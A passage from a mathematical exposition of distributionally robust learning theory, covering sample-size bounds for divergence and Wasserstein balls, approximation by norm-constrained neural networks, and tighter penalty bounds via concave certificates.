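The rate is n^(−1/(2k*)), which is slower than Duchi and Namkoong's for every k. At k = 2 it is n^(−1/4) instead of n^(−1/2), so halving the error takes 16 times as much data instead of 4. The rate is slower because the root is taken last. Uniform convergence controls the k*-th moments to within about 1/√n, and the root can magnify this gap. At k = 2, a gap of 0.01 between two moments becomes 0.1 if one of them is 0, but only 0.005 if they are 1 and 1.01. The proof has to cover moments near 0. Such moments come from rare losses, and the sample moment then usually varies by much less than 1/√n, but the proof does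 not use this fact.

With k = 2, ρ = 0.5, M = 1 and η = 0.05, the second term alone exceeds 1 until n reaches about 81,000, and it falls to 0.1 only at about 800 million observations. The paper also bounds the worst-case risk itself from training data, but that bound includes an added constant of 1, so it is uninformative for losses between 0 and 1.

The theorem assumes a bounded data space and upper semicontinuous losses, as Lee and Raginsky do for Wasserstein balls. The interval example satisfies neither condition. The line is unbounded, and when the true label is 1, the loss of a closed interval is 0 at the endpoints and 1 just outside them, so it is not upper semicontinuous. Divergence balls do not involve moving points, so these conditions are probably unnecessary for a proof.

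Zhou and Liu work out the bound for linear classifiers, Gaussian kernels and networks with one hidden layer. But in these cases they bound Rad_n by covering numbers in the supremum norm. When these numbers are finite, Duchi and Namkoong's theorem already applies and gives a faster rate. In Zhou and Liu's simulations with linear classifiers, the test loss fell faster with n for larger k. Both theories predict this for k below 2, so the simulations do not favour the slower rate.

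### For 0–1 loss, one number decides

With 0–1 loss the problem simplifies, because a classifier's worst-case error depends only on its ordinary error e. Suppose that an adversary reweights the data in some complicated way. Replace the factors on the misclassified cases by their average, and do the same for the correctly classified cases. The total weight of the errors stays the same. The divergence cannot rise, because f_k is convex and averaging its argument can only lower its mean. The adversary therefore needs only two factors, one for errors and one for correct cases. If the errors end up with total weight q, the factors must be q/e and (1 − q)/(1 − e). The worst-case error, written I(e), is the largest q for which

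e·f_k(q/e) + (1 − e)·f_k((1 − q)/(1 − e)) ≤ ρ.

This condition depends on the classifier and P only through e. I(e) rises with e until it reaches 1 at e = e_c, and stays at 1 for larger e.

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) showed in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that if one classifier has a smaller error than another on the sample, its worst-case error around the sample is also smaller, unless both worst-case errors are 1. So ordinary empirical risk minimisation also solves the robust problem, and choosing a regularisation setting by worst-case error rather than ordinary error makes no difference.

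In practice, learners train on smoother substitutes for 0–1 loss, such as the logistic loss, and the two methods can then give different classifiers. For models with a single real-valued output, Hu and colleagues show that any stationary point of robust training is also a stationary point of ordinary training with a steeper loss, which penalizes badly misclassified cases more heavily. They consider the result too pessimistic for a method meant to handle changed distributions, because the steeper loss makes training sensitive to outliers without making the classifier robust in terms of errors.

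An experiment by Duchi and Namkoong complicates this verdict. They trained digit classifiers on handwritten digits mixed with 10 per cent typewritten ones, using k = 2 and ρ = 50. Robust training reduced the error on typewritten digits from 2.1 to 0.6 per cent and raised the error on handwritten ones by at most about 0.2 percentage points. On the training mixture these changes roughly cancel, so by the argument above the worst-case error over the ball hardly changes. The gain on the typewritten minority is useful, but worst-case 0–1 error does not measure it. At this radius, any classifier that errs on more than 1 per cent of cases has a worst-case error of 100 per cent.

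### The chi-square ball in numbers

At k = 2 the condition on q becomes (q − e)² ≤ 2ρe(1 − e), and so

I(e) = e + √(2ρe(1 − e)) for e < 1/(1 + 2ρ), and I(e) = 1 for larger e.

With ρ = 0.5, the formula is e + √(e(1 − e)), which reaches 1 at e = 0.5. An ordinary error of 0.01 gives a worst-case error of about 0.11, and a worst-case error of 0.01 requires an ordinary error of about 0.0001. For small errors the square root dominates, so reducing the worst-case error tenfold requires reducing the ordinary error a hundredfold.

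This translates directly into a sample size. Suppose the learner chooses among a million classifiers, at least one of which never errs, and picks any that makes no mistake on the sample. A classifier with an error above e gets through n cases without a mistake with probability at most exp(−en). The chance that any of the million does so is at most 5 per cent once

n ≥ (log 1,000,000 + log 20)/e ≈ 16.8/e.

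An ordinary error of 0.01 requires about 1,700 observations. A worst-case error of 0.01 requires about 170,000.

### Two regimes of sensitivity

Aigner-Horev and colleagues turn this kind of calculation into a theorem for every k > 1 and every class of finite VC dimension. They need to know how far apart I(e) and I(ê) can be when the error on the sample, ê, differs from e by Δ. Up to a constant that depends on k, and as long as both errors are below e_c, the difference is at most

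- Δ + ρ^(1/k)·Δ^(1−1/k) if e ≤ Δ, and
- Δ + ρ^(1/k)·Δ/e^(1/k) if e > Δ.

When the error e is no larger than the gap, the change in worst-case error scales with a fractional power of the gap, so a small gap in error can produce a much larger one in worst-case error. When e is larger than the gap, the change is proportional to the gap, with a factor that falls as e rises. In the chi-square example with ρ = 0.5, increasing the error from 0 to 0.01 raises the worst-case error by 0.11, while increasing it from 0.25 to 0.26 raises the worst-case error by only 0.016.

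Small errors are also easier to estimate. The standard deviation of ê is √(e(1 − e)/n), which is small when e is small. VC theory provides a uniform version of this. Up to logarithms, with high probability, every classifier in the class has a gap of at most a constant times √(er) + r, where r = (v + log(1/η))/n. The table shows whether the greater precision makes up for the greater sensitivity by multiplying the standard deviation by the slope (the derivative of I) for a single classifier, with k = 2, ρ = 0.5 and n = 10,000.

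| Ordinary error | Worst-case error | Slope | Standard deviation of ê | Slope × standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.033 | 16.8 | 0.0003 | 0.005 |
| 0.01 | 0.11 | 5.9 | 0.0010 | 0.006 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 2.3 | 0.0030 | 0.007 |
| 0.25 | 0.68 | 1.6 | 0.0043 | 0.007 |
| 0.4 | 0.89 | 1.2 | 0.0049 | 0.006 |

At k = 2 the two effects almost cancel, and the worst-case error is about equally hard to estimate at every level. The typical deviation is below 0.01, while the general bound of Duchi and Namkoong is 3.6 for the same k, ρ and n.

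For other orders, the part of the product that depends on ρ is proportional to e^(1/2 − 1/k). When k is below 2, this part grows as e falls, so the hardest classifiers to assess are those with an error of about r, which is barely distinguishable from zero in a sample. When k is above 2, it grows with e, so the hardest are those with an error close to e_c.

### Sample sizes for classifiers

Let a be the largest excess worst-case risk that the learner will accept, and 1 − η the required confidence. The realizable case assumes that some classifier in the class never errs under P. The agnostic case assumes nothing about P. Aigner-Horev and colleagues prove that the necessary and sufficient sample sizes are of order

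- max{1/a, ρ^(1/(k−1))/a^k*} · (v + log(1/η)) in the realizable case, and
- max{1/a², ρ^(1/(k−1))/a^max(k*, 2)} · (v + log(1/η)) in the agnostic case, up to logarithmic factors.

The hidden constants depend on k. Ordinary empirical risk minimisation attains both, up to logarithms.

In the realizable case, the chosen classifier makes no mistakes on the sample, so its ordinary error is at most of order r, again up to a logarithm, and its worst-case error is at most of order r + ρ^(1/k)·r^(1/k*). Requiring this bound to be at most a gives the stated sample size. For the lower bound, any learner that guarantees a worst-case error of a also guarantees an ordinary error of e, where I(e) = a. By classical theory, this requires on the order of (v + log(1/η))/e observations, provided that the class has at least three members and that a and η are small.

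Aigner-Horev and colleagues remove the logarithm from the realizable upper bound by using a known learner that takes a majority vote among several classifiers from the class. The vote may lie outside the class. For some classes this is necessary, because no learner that must pick a member of the class can avoid the extra logarithm.

The agnostic upper bound depends on the two ranges where the worst-case error can be hardest to estimate. Errors near zero contribute r + ρ^(1/k)·r^(1/k*), and errors near e_c contribute √r multiplied by a factor that grows with ρ. Each contribution has a matching lower bound. For errors near zero, the realizable lower bound applies because an agnostic learner may also face a realizable distribution. For errors near e_c, the proof uses distributions on which even the best classifier's error is a fixed fraction of e_c, and the labels are so noisy that a learner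 cannot tell from a sample which classifier is best.

The table shows how the sample size grows as a shrinks, for a fixed positive radius.

| Ball | Realizable | Agnostic |
|---|---|---|
| none (ρ = 0) | 1/a | 1/a² |
| k = 3 | 1/a^1.5 | 1/a² |
| k = 2 | 1/a² | 1/a² |
| k = 1.5 | 1/a³ | 1/a³ |

Without an adversary, learning takes far fewer samples when the data are noise-free than when they are noisy. For k ≤ 2 this advantage disappears, because the adversary magnifies tiny errors that would otherwise be harmless. When the data are noisy and k ≥ 2, robustness increases the required sample size by only a constant factor, of order 1 + ρ^(1/(k−1)).

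For the chi-square ball, Zhou and Liu (2023) had proved upper and lower bounds of order 1/a² and 1/a in the realizable case, and 1/a⁴ and 1/a² in the agnostic case. The true order turned out to be 1/a² in both cases. For a = 0.01, this lowers the agnostic upper bound from 100 million to 10,000, before constants and the VC dimension. Aigner-Horev and colleagues attribute the looser bound to a cruder estimate, which bounds I(e) by a multiple of √e at every level and so treats all errors as if they were close to zero.

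### Small radii and the Kullback–Leibler limit

As the radius ρ goes to 0, the terms that contain ρ vanish and leave the classical sample sizes. In the realizable case, the sample size has the classical order once ρ is of order a or smaller. In the agnostic case, it has the classical order at much larger radii, up to a constant for k ≥ 2 and up to about a^(2−k) for k < 2. With k = 1.5 and a = 0.01, this limit on the radius is about 0.1.

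The bounds of Duchi and Namkoong and of Zhou and Liu grow without limit as ρ shrinks, because their proofs control the dual objective for all shifts between −M/(c − 1) and M, and this interval becomes infinitely long as c approaches 1. Aigner-Horev and colleagues avoid the problem by working with I(e) directly, without a dual variable. This approach requires 0–1 loss, because if the loss can take many values, a function's worst-case risk depends on the whole distribution of its losses, which cannot be reduced to a single number.

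The constants also grow without limit as k falls towards 1, the Kullback–Leibler case. In that case, I(e) is approximately ρ/log(1/e) for small e, so it falls extremely slowly as e shrinks. With ρ = 0.5, a worst-case error of 0.1 requires an ordinary error of about 0.0003, and a worst-case error of 0.01 requires one below 10⁻²⁴. Aigner-Horev and colleagues leave the sample sizes for this divergence open and suggest that they may not be polynomial in 1/a. For realizable data, the sample size must grow at least as fast as exp(ρ/a), so it is not polynomial in 1/a. This follows from their own argument, which only requires I to be increasing.

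## Bounding the approximation error against a Hölder class

The approximation error A_n, the second term in the bound 2G_n + A_n, is the amount by which the smallest worst-case risk in F_n exceeds that of the target f*, the best function in H^α. More data reduces A_n only if the learner also enlarges the network class. To bound A_n, we first bound the difference between two worst-case risks in terms of a distance between a network h in F_n and f*, then show that some network in F_n is close to f*.

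### From risks to distances

Let Λ₀ be the Lipschitz constant of the loss as a function of the prediction error alone. At any point (x, y), the losses of h and f* differ by at most Λ₀|h(x) − f*(x)|. Under any single distribution Q,

R_Q(h) − R_Q(f*) ≤ Λ₀ · E_Q|h(X) − f*(X)| ≤ Λ₀ · sup |h(x) − f*(x)|,

where the supremum runs over the support of Q. A difference of two suprema is at most the supremum of the differences, so the same bound holds for the worst-case risks if the supremum runs over every input that the adversary can reach.

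For example, the quantile loss at level 0.9 is 0.9 per unit of error when a prediction is too low and 0.1 when it is too high, so Λ₀ = 0.9. If a network is within 0.1 of f* at all reachable inputs, its worst-case risk exceeds that of f* by at most 0.09.

In a divergence ball the adversary can only reach the support of P. Hölder's inequality then gives a weaker requirement, because it bounds E_Q|h(X) − f*(X)| by

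(1 + k(k − 1)ρ)^(1/k) · E_P[|h(X) − f*(X)|^k*]^(1/k*).

For k = 2 and ρ = 0.5, this is √2 times the root mean square distance under P, so the network may be far off on rare inputs.

### When inputs leave the unit cube

A Wasserstein adversary can move inputs outside the support of P. Approximation theorems usually assume inputs in the unit cube [0, 1]^d and bound the distance between a function and its approximation only there.

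Suppose a single input is uniform on [0, 1], the response is always 1, and the target is the constant 1. A standard approximating network sums 101 tent functions with peaks at 0, 0.01, 0.02, …, 1, each of which falls to zero at a distance of 0.01 from its peak. The sum equals the target everywhere on the cube [0, 1], but it is 0 below −0.01 and above 1.01. In a Wasserstein ball of order 1 and radius 0.05, the adversary can move the outermost 21 per cent of the inputs at each end past these points. Under absolute loss, the network's worst-case risk is then at least 0.42, while the target's is 0.05.

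In their 2023 paper on adversarial risk, Liu and colleagues assume that perturbed inputs stay inside the cube. This assumption is natural for pixel brightness, which has a minimum and a maximum. For other data, one can shrink the inputs to leave a margin of δ, but that works only at order infinity, because at finite orders the adversary may move a little mass any distance.

In the 2025 paper, Liu and colleagues switch to ordinary risk before they measure any distance. The worst-case risk of h is at most R_P(h) + δΛ₀(K + 1), and that of f* is at least R_P(f*). Since P itself has its inputs in the cube,

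A_n ≤ Λ₀ · inf over h in F_n of sup over the cube of |h(x) − f*(x)| + δΛ₀(K + 1).

The last term remains even if a network matches f* perfectly.

Clipping the inputs inside the network gives a smaller error term. The function max(x, 0) − max(x − 1, 0) maps any number to the nearest point in [0, 1], and placing it in front of the network multiplies the weight norms by at most 4. Outside the cube, the clipped network's error is at most its error at the nearest point of the cube, plus the change in f* between the two points. On average over any distribution in the ball, inputs lie at most δ from the cube. The extra term is therefore δΛ₀ times the Lipschitz constant of f*, without the factor K. This improves A_n but not the rate of the whole bound, because the estimation error of Liu and colleagues also contains δK.

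### The approximation theorem

Jiao, Wang and Yang (2022), in *Approximation bounds for norm constrained neural networks*, prove that for every K ≥ 1 and every function in H^α, some network with weight norms capped at K lies within a constant times

K^(−α/(d+1))

of the function everywhere on the unit cube. The network needs

- a width of at least a constant times K^((2d+α)/(2d+2)), and
- at least 2⌈log₂(d + r)⌉ + 2 hidden layers.

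The constants depend only on d and α. The whole number in α = r + β is r. Since β must be positive, r = 1 when α = 2. The theorem sets no upper limit on width or depth, so it also covers networks with more parameters than observations.

K has to grow even though the target's own slope is limited, because K caps the product of the weight norms, which can be larger than the slope. For example, the function |x| has slope 1, but Huster and colleagues, whom Jiao, Wang and Yang cite, showed that no network with K below 2 can represent it. A network with K = 2 can represent it as max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0).

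For α = 2, an error of 0.1 requires K = 10^((d+1)/2) if we ignore constants. The minimum width is then proportional to K for every d.

| | d = 4 | d = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| K for an error of 0.1 | 316 | 32 billion |
| Hidden layers | 8 | 12 |

Each additional input multiplies K by √10, or about 3.2. With 20 inputs, halving the error from 0.1 to 0.05 multiplies K by about 1,450.

### How the construction works

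Jiao, Wang and Yang build the network explicitly:

1. Place a grid with spacing 1/N in the cube. At each of the (N + 1)^d grid points, take the Taylor polynomial of degree r of the target. Within one grid step, its error is of order N^(−α).
2. Multiply each polynomial by a tent function that is 1 at its grid point and 0 at all the others. The tents add up to 1 everywhere in the cube, so the sum of these products is a weighted average of nearby polynomials, also with an error of order N^(−α).
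3. Build the multiplications out of ramps, the functions max(x − b, 0) that a network computes. For x between 0 and 1, x² is the integral of 2·max(x − b, 0) over b from 0 to 1, and an average over k ramps approximates it to within 1/(2k²). Squares give products through xy = 2[((x + y)/2)² − (x/2)² − (y/2)²]. Longer products come from multiplying in pairs, which is why the depth contains log₂(d + r).
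4. Add everything up. The tents have slope N, so each piece has a weight norm of order N. The norms of about N^d pieces add up to K of order N^(d+1).

Since N is of order K^(1/(d+1)), the error N^(−α) becomes K^(−α/(d+1)). The products must be as accurate as the polynomials, so k is of order N^(α/2), and N^d pieces of this width give the required total width.

The ramps in step 3 keep the norms small. Yarotsky earlier approximated x² by composing a sawtooth function with itself, which reduces the error exponentially with depth. With 20 hidden layers, his network has an error of about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, but the bound on its weight norms is 627. About 1,450 ramps in a single layer achieve the same accuracy with a norm of 3.

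The hidden constants are enormous. For d = 4 and α = 2, the explicit version of the theorem guarantees an error of 0.1 only when K reaches about 7 × 10¹⁵, whereas K would be about 316 if the constants were 1. Part of this excess is easy to remove. The proof multiplies the error of the Taylor polynomials by 2^d, the number of tents that overlap at a point. This factor is unnecessary because an average of polynomials can't have a larger error than the worst of them. Without it, K falls to about 10¹³. Most of the remaining excess comes from the multiplication networks, whose norms multiply at every level of pairing.

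Adding the norms also overstates how steep the network is. At most 2^d tents overlap at any point, so the slope is of order N, or K^(1/(d+1)), while the cap sums over all N^d pieces.

### A lower bound from counting functions

Jiao, Wang and Yang also show that for d > 2α, no network class with cap K and L hidden layers can approximate all of H^α with an error smaller than a constant times

(K√L)^(−2α/(d−2α)),

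however wide the networks are. They divide the cube into N^d cells and place a smooth bump of height about N^(−α) in each, pointing up or down. All 2^(N^d) combinations of signs belong to H^α, and at least 2^(N^d/4) of them differ from one another in more than about an eighth of the cells. If networks could approximate each of these to within a small fraction of the bump height, there would have to be just as many clearly different networks.

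But the norm cap limits that number. The Rademacher complexity of the class on n points in the cube is at most K√(2(L + 2 + log(d + 1))/n), whatever the width, and a class with small complexity cannot contain many functions that differ clearly on the same points. The logarithm of their number is at most of order K²L divided by the square of the distance between them. Here that distance is about N^(−α) and the logarithm is of order N^d, so N^d can be at most of order K²L·N^(2α). If d > 2α, this inequality fails for large N, and the value of N at which it fails gives the lower bound on the approximation error.

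With d = 20, α = 2 and 12 hidden layers, an error of 0.1 therefore requires K to be at least about 2,900, again ignoring constants. The construction uses 32 billion, and the true requirement lies between the two. The lower bound does not apply at d = 4 and α = 2, because d equals 2α.

For α = 1 and d ≥ 3, a different proof gives an explicit constant. It compares a function's average over n points with its integral over the cube. For any n points, the average and integral of some function in H^1 differ by at least a constant times n^(−1/d), but for suitably chosen points the difference is at most of order K√(L/n) for every network in the class. With 20 inputs, 12 hidden layers and K = 10, every such network class has an approximation error of at least 0.073 for some function in H^1. Raising K to 1,000 lowers this bound only to 0.044.

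### Networks without a norm limit

Without a cap on the norms, the approximation error falls much faster as the network grows. The survey by Jiao and colleagues cites Yarotsky's result that a network with q parameters can approximate functions with α bounded derivatives to within q^(−α/d), up to logarithmic factors. For α = 2 and an error of 0.1, this gives about 100 parameters for d = 4 and 10 billion for d = 20. For α of at most 1, the survey gives a rate of (WL)^(−2α/d) for width W and depth L, with a small logarithmic improvement. At a fixed depth, with α = 1 and d = 4, making the network ten times wider cuts the error by a factor of 3.2. The factor is 1.7 in the norm-constrained theorem, where the error is of order W^(−2α/(2d+α)) at the minimum width.

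Norm-constrained networks also have a slower rate in regression. For ordinary squared loss, Jiao, Wang and Yang obtain an excess risk of order n^(−α/(d+2α+1)) with these networks, up to a logarithmic factor, while the best possible rate for H^α is n^(−2α/(d+2α)). For d = 4 and α = 2, halving the error takes about 23 times as much data under the norm-constrained rate and 4 times as much under the best one. For d = 20, the factors are about 5,800 and 64. Not all of this gap is due to the norm cap, since their estimation bound falls only like 1/√n and does not use the faster rates that squared loss allows.

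Robust bounds incur this loss because of the learned network, not the approximating one. A network that stays within 0.01 of f* at every reachable input has a worst-case risk at most 0.01Λ₀ above that of f*, even if it zigzags with a slope of 1,000. But training does not guarantee that the learned network f̂ stays this close to f*. It fits the sample and may be very steep elsewhere, and at order 1 the worst-case risk can exceed the ordinary risk by δ times the steepest slope of the loss. If the class allowed unlimited slopes, the estimation bound of Liu and colleagues would be infinite.

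### Why squared loss squares the error

Under squared loss, the ordinary excess of h over f₀ is the mean squared distance between the two functions. A network that differs from f₀ by 0.1 everywhere therefore has an excess of 0.01. Under absolute loss without noise, its excess would be 0.1.

Liu and colleagues use this identity in their theorem for squared loss and balls of order 2 or higher. After the switch to ordinary risk, they must bound R_P(h) − R_P(f*). Since f₀ has the smallest ordinary risk of all functions, this difference is at most R_P(h) − R_P(f₀), so the network only has to approximate f₀. The approximation term becomes K^(−2α/(d+1)), and the terms that depend on the radius are of order (δK + δ + δ²) log n. The proof requires f₀ to belong to H^α, but the theorem does not state this condition.

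Squaring the error reduces the required K to its square root. Ignoring constants, for α = 2 and an excess of 0.1, K falls from 316 to 18 when d = 4, and from 32 billion to about 180,000 when d = 20.

The same bound can fail for worst-case risk itself, which can have a kink at its minimum, so the proof uses the switch despite the δK it adds. In the earlier linear example, the worst-case risk of f(x) = bx was (√((1 − b)² + 1) + δ|b|)². At δ = 0.8 the minimum is at b = 0, where |b| has a kink. The excess is 0.032 at b = 0.1 and 0.0027 at b = 0.01, so reducing the distance tenfold reduces the excess only about twelvefold, not a hundredfold.

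### Why the theorems ask for α of at least 1

The approximation theorem holds for every α > 0, but both papers by Liu and colleagues assume α ≥ 1, which ensures that every function in H^α has a finite Lipschitz constant. The 2025 proof of the bound on excess worst-case risk for Lipschitz losses doesn't use this fact. The later step from excess worst-case risk to ordinary excess risk under another distribution in the ball does, because the worst-case risk of a comparison function g in H^α may exceed its ordinary risk by 2δΛ₀(1 + the Lipschitz constant of g).

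Liu and colleagues take this Lipschitz constant to be at most 1, which gives the earlier term 4δΛ₀. This is correct for α = 1, but for larger α the definition of H^α bounds each partial derivative by 1, so changing all d inputs at once can change g by more than the distance moved. For example, sin((x₁ + x₂)/√2) belongs to H² but has a Lipschitz constant of √2 when distance is the larger of the two coordinate changes. The Lipschitz constant never exceeds d, so 2(d + 1)δΛ₀ can safely replace 4δΛ₀.

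For α < 1 the class contains functions that are infinitely steep at a point, such as min(√|x|, 1) at zero. The argument still works but gives a weaker bound. Moving an input by t changes a function in the class by at most t^α, so an average move of δ changes it by at most δ^α on average. At δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.1 for α = 0.5, compared with 0.01 for α = 1.

### The earlier bound for adversarial risk

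Liu and colleagues (2023) tried to include approximation error in the theory of adversarial training. The earlier analyses they list bounded only the estimation error, assuming that the target is itself a network in the class. They call a model misspecified when this assumption fails.

They assume bounded data, a continuous loss that is Lipschitz in the prediction, and inputs that stay in the cube. Their bound on the excess adversarial risk is the sum of an estimation part of order

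Kδ/n + WL√(log(W²L) · log n / n) + n^(−min(1/2, α/d)),

with an additional factor of log n in the last term if d = 2α, and an approximation part of order

(K/(log K)^g)^(−α/(d+1)), with g = ⌈log₂(d + r)⌉.

The logarithms in the approximation part matter at realistic sizes. With α = 2 and the values of K in the table above, including them makes the approximation part 0.82 for d = 4 and 0.46 for d = 20, rather than 0.1. The theorem of Jiao, Wang and Yang, which the 2025 paper uses, has no logarithmic factor.

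The attack size δ appears only in the term Kδ/n. One can obtain such a term by restricting the adversary to a grid of positions around each sample point, with spacing of order δ/n. Rounding the worst position to this grid changes the network's output by at most order Kδ/n, and the number of positions enters the bound only through its logarithm. Liu and colleagues remark that the rate holds even if δ grows with n, but the cube is only one unit wide, so a δ above 1 gives the adversary no new positions. The attack term is therefore always smaller than the other terms when K is well below n.

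They also evaluate the same adversarially trained network under other risks, and the part of the bound that depends on the attack is then quite different.

| Loss | Excess risk | Attack term |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz | adversarial | Kδ/n |
| Lipschitz | ordinary | δ |
| Lipschitz | worst-case, order-1 Wasserstein ball | Kδ |
| squared | adversarial | Kδ |

For squared loss, the approximation term improves to K^(−2α/(d+1)), up to logarithms, but the attack term increases from Kδ/n to Kδ, so the bound is better only for small attacks. With K = 30, δ = 0.05 and n = 10,000, the attack term increases from 0.00015 to 1.5.

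Liu and colleagues interpret the δ term in the ordinary excess as theoretical evidence that adversarial robustness can hurt accuracy. An upper bound that grows with δ is consistent with this claim but does not prove it, because the true excess could be much smaller. They acknowledge that a complete analysis would also need lower bounds.

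## Bounding the cost of the ambiguity set

Liu and colleagues' bound has a third term, of order δK. More data does not reduce this term, and raising the norm cap K increases it while lowering the approximation error.

### Where the δK term comes from

The excess worst-case risk is at most 2G_n + max(A_n, 0). The worst-case risk of any network in the class exceeds its ordinary risk by a penalty between 0 and δΛ₀(K + 1), where Λ₀ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss as a function of the prediction error.

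Liu and colleagues replace worst-case risks with ordinary ones in both terms. In G_n, the penalties around P and P_n may differ by up to δΛ₀(K + 1), and G_n enters the bound twice. In A_n, the network's penalty adds the same amount once more. The total is

3δΛ₀(K + 1).

For the absolute loss with K = 10 and δ = 0.05, this term is 1.65. If predictions and responses lie between −1 and 1, the excess risk cannot exceed 2, so this term alone makes the bound nearly useless.

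Liu and colleagues use the same term at every order, because a ball of higher order lies inside the order-1 ball with the same radius. This term is larger than necessary for smooth losses, since the penalty at higher orders depends mainly on typical slopes rather than the steepest one. Reducing it requires a limit on how fast the gradient changes, which the networks in their theorem don't satisfy because they have kinks. Liu and colleagues suggest that networks with controlled second derivatives might give faster rates, but note that little is known about the size of such classes or how well they approximate smooth functions.

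### Whether the term is necessary

The proof treats the two penalties in G_n as if one could be at its maximum while the other is zero, but they are often nearly equal. In the earlier example with f(x) = 3x, unbounded data, order 1 and δ = 0.05, the penalty is exactly 0.2 around both P and P_n. The worst-case gap therefore equals the ordinary gap, but the proof allows it to be 0.2 larger.

Liu and colleagues do not examine whether the term is necessary. The argument that follows is not in their paper, but combines their lemmas with the proof of Lee and Raginsky. Suppose that the data space is bounded and its inputs fill the unit cube, so that the adversary cannot leave it. Two changes remove the δK term:

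- For A_n, the approximation theorem now covers every input that the adversary can reach, so there is no need to switch to ordinary risk.
- For G_n, covering the dual losses adds only the multiplier term, which depends on K through a logarithm and shrinks as n grows.

The table compares 3δ(K + 1) with this multiplier term for the absolute loss at order 1, where δ = 0.05 and predictions and responses lie between −1 and 1.

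| K | 3δ(K + 1), for every n | Multiplier term, n = 10,000 | Multiplier term, n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.65 | 0.88 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 15.15 | 1.13 | 0.11 |

The rest of the bound has the same order either way, so on bounded data the excess worst-case risk can tend to zero at a fixed radius if the networks grow slowly enough with n. The published bound guarantees this only if δK tends to zero.

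This argument fails on unbounded data, because two networks can agree on the whole cube and differ without limit outside it. For example, f(x) = 0 and f(x) = 9·max(x − 1, 0) make identical predictions on all data with inputs between 0 and 1. Under the absolute loss at order 1 and δ = 0.05, however, their penalties are 0.05 and 0.5, a difference that no distance measured on the cube can account for.

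Clipping the inputs inside every network, as in the previous section, repairs the argument at least for the absolute loss at order 1. Clipped networks that are close on the cube are close everywhere. The multiplier must be at least 1, since otherwise the adversary could raise the loss without limit by moving responses. At such multipliers, the adversary never gains by moving a data point more than one unit, because a clipped network takes all its values on the cube. The dual losses therefore change by no more than the multiplier does, and a finite grid covers the multipliers. If predictions are at most M in absolute value, each dual loss exceeds the original loss by at most 2M, so the usual tools apply even when responses are unbounded. The remaining term is δ times the Lipschitz constant of the target, without the factor K.

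### A concave curve in place of the Lipschitz constant

Another way to reduce the term is to bound the penalty more carefully. Chu (2026), in *Concave Certificates*, starts from the largest rise in loss that an adversary can cause by moving any one sample point by at most t. Call this Δ(t), and let C be the smallest concave function that is never below Δ. At order 1,

R_n(f; δ) − R_n(f) ≤ C(δ).

Moving a point by t raises its loss by at most C(t). Since C is concave, its average over all moves is at most its value at the average move. The average move is at most δ, so the average loss rises by at most C(δ). For order p, the same argument works with t^p in place of t. If the loss has Lipschitz constant Λ, the line Λt is a concave function above Δ, so C(δ) is at most δΛ.

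Chu also proves a lower bound. The adversary can move a fraction δ/t of the mass at each sample point by up to a distance t. This raises the loss at that point by δ/t times the largest increase in loss within distance t, and the adversary can choose the t ≥ δ that maximizes this rise for each point.

Computing Δ exactly for a deep network is usually intractable. Chu instead finds a concave upper bound for each layer and composes these bounds into an "adversarial score". For linear layers, the ReLU function max(x, 0) and the Huber loss, the upper bound is a straight line whose slope is the Lipschitz constant. The score therefore does not improve on the Lipschitz bound for the norm-constrained networks of Liu and colleagues, apart from the effect of limiting their outputs. If predictions lie between −M and M, the same reasoning gives a penalty under the absolute loss of at most min(δK, 2M)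 + δ. With M = 1, K = 100 and δ = 0.05, this is 2.05, compared with 5.05 without the limit on predictions.

Layers that level off have tighter bounds. For the hyperbolic tangent, the concave bound is 2·tanh(t/2), which is smaller than the linear bound t for t > 0. The table applies the concave bound to f(x) = tanh(100x) under absolute loss, when only inputs may move.

| Radius | Lipschitz bound | Concave bound |
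|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.100 | 0.0999 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 0.02 | 2.00 | 1.52 |
| 0.05 | 5.00 | 1.97 |

The concave bound improves most on the Lipschitz bound at large radii, where the improvement matters least because this function's outputs lie between −1 and 1, so no move can raise the loss by more than 2. The concave bound is at most 24 per cent lower than the smaller of 2 and the Lipschitz bound, and this largest reduction occurs at δ = 0.02.

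The gain is greater for losses with no finite Lipschitz constant. For the loss √|u| and f(x) = 3x, again with only inputs moving, the concave bound at δ = 0.05 is √0.15 ≈ 0.39, while the Lipschitz bound is infinite.

Chu trained a network with two layers of 16 hyperbolic tangent units to predict travel times to the centre of Madrid from the coordinates of 1,000 points on the road network. The score stayed below the Lipschitz bound at every radius up to 0.001. Chu calls the score "significantly tighter" but does not quantify the difference. A first-order estimate from the gradient was sometimes too low, so it could not serve as a bound.

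Chu also studies how much an adversary of order infinity adds to Rademacher complexity. For linear functions, an attack of size δ raises the output by the same amount at every data point, so the random signs nearly cancel and the addition is at most δ/√n times the largest weight norm. For networks, the rise varies from point to point, and the general bound is δ times the product of the weight norms, which does not shrink with n for fixed δ. Earlier bounds do shrink with n but grow with the width and depth of the network. For a network the size of GPT-3 and a billion samples, Chu reports 8.13 for an earlier bound and 0.998 for the new one, before multiplying either by weight norms. The second figure assumes δ = n^(−1/d), and the new bound may not be the smaller one for other choices of δ.

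### From worst-case risk to a new distribution

A small excess worst-case risk also limits the ordinary excess risk under the distribution on which people use the model. Let Q be any distribution in the Wasserstein ball around P, and let g be any function in H^α, with Lipschitz constant Λ_g. Three inequalities are enough:

- R_Q(f) ≤ R_P(f; δ), because Q lies in the ball.
- R_P(g; δ) ≤ R_P(g) + δΛ₀(Λ_g + 1), by the bound on the penalty.
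- R_P(g) ≤ R_Q(g) + δΛ₀(Λ_g + 1), by the same bound with the ball centred at Q.

Adding them gives

R_Q(f) − R_Q(g) ≤ [R_P(f; δ) − R_P(g; δ)] + 2δΛ₀(Λ_g + 1).

The bracket is at most the excess worst-case risk of f. If Λ_g ≤ 1, the last term is at most 4δΛ₀, the value Liu and colleagues state for all α ≥ 1. As the previous section noted, Λ_g can exceed 1 when α > 1.

The stated inequality itself can then fail, not just its proof. Take 100 inputs, α = 2, the absolute loss and

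g(x) = sin((x₁ + … + x₁₀₀ − 50)/10),

which belongs to H² and has Lipschitz constant 10. Under P, all 100 inputs equal the same number, drawn evenly between 0.47 and 0.53, and Y = g(X) without noise. Let δ = 0.001, and let Q be the distribution after every input rises by 0.001.

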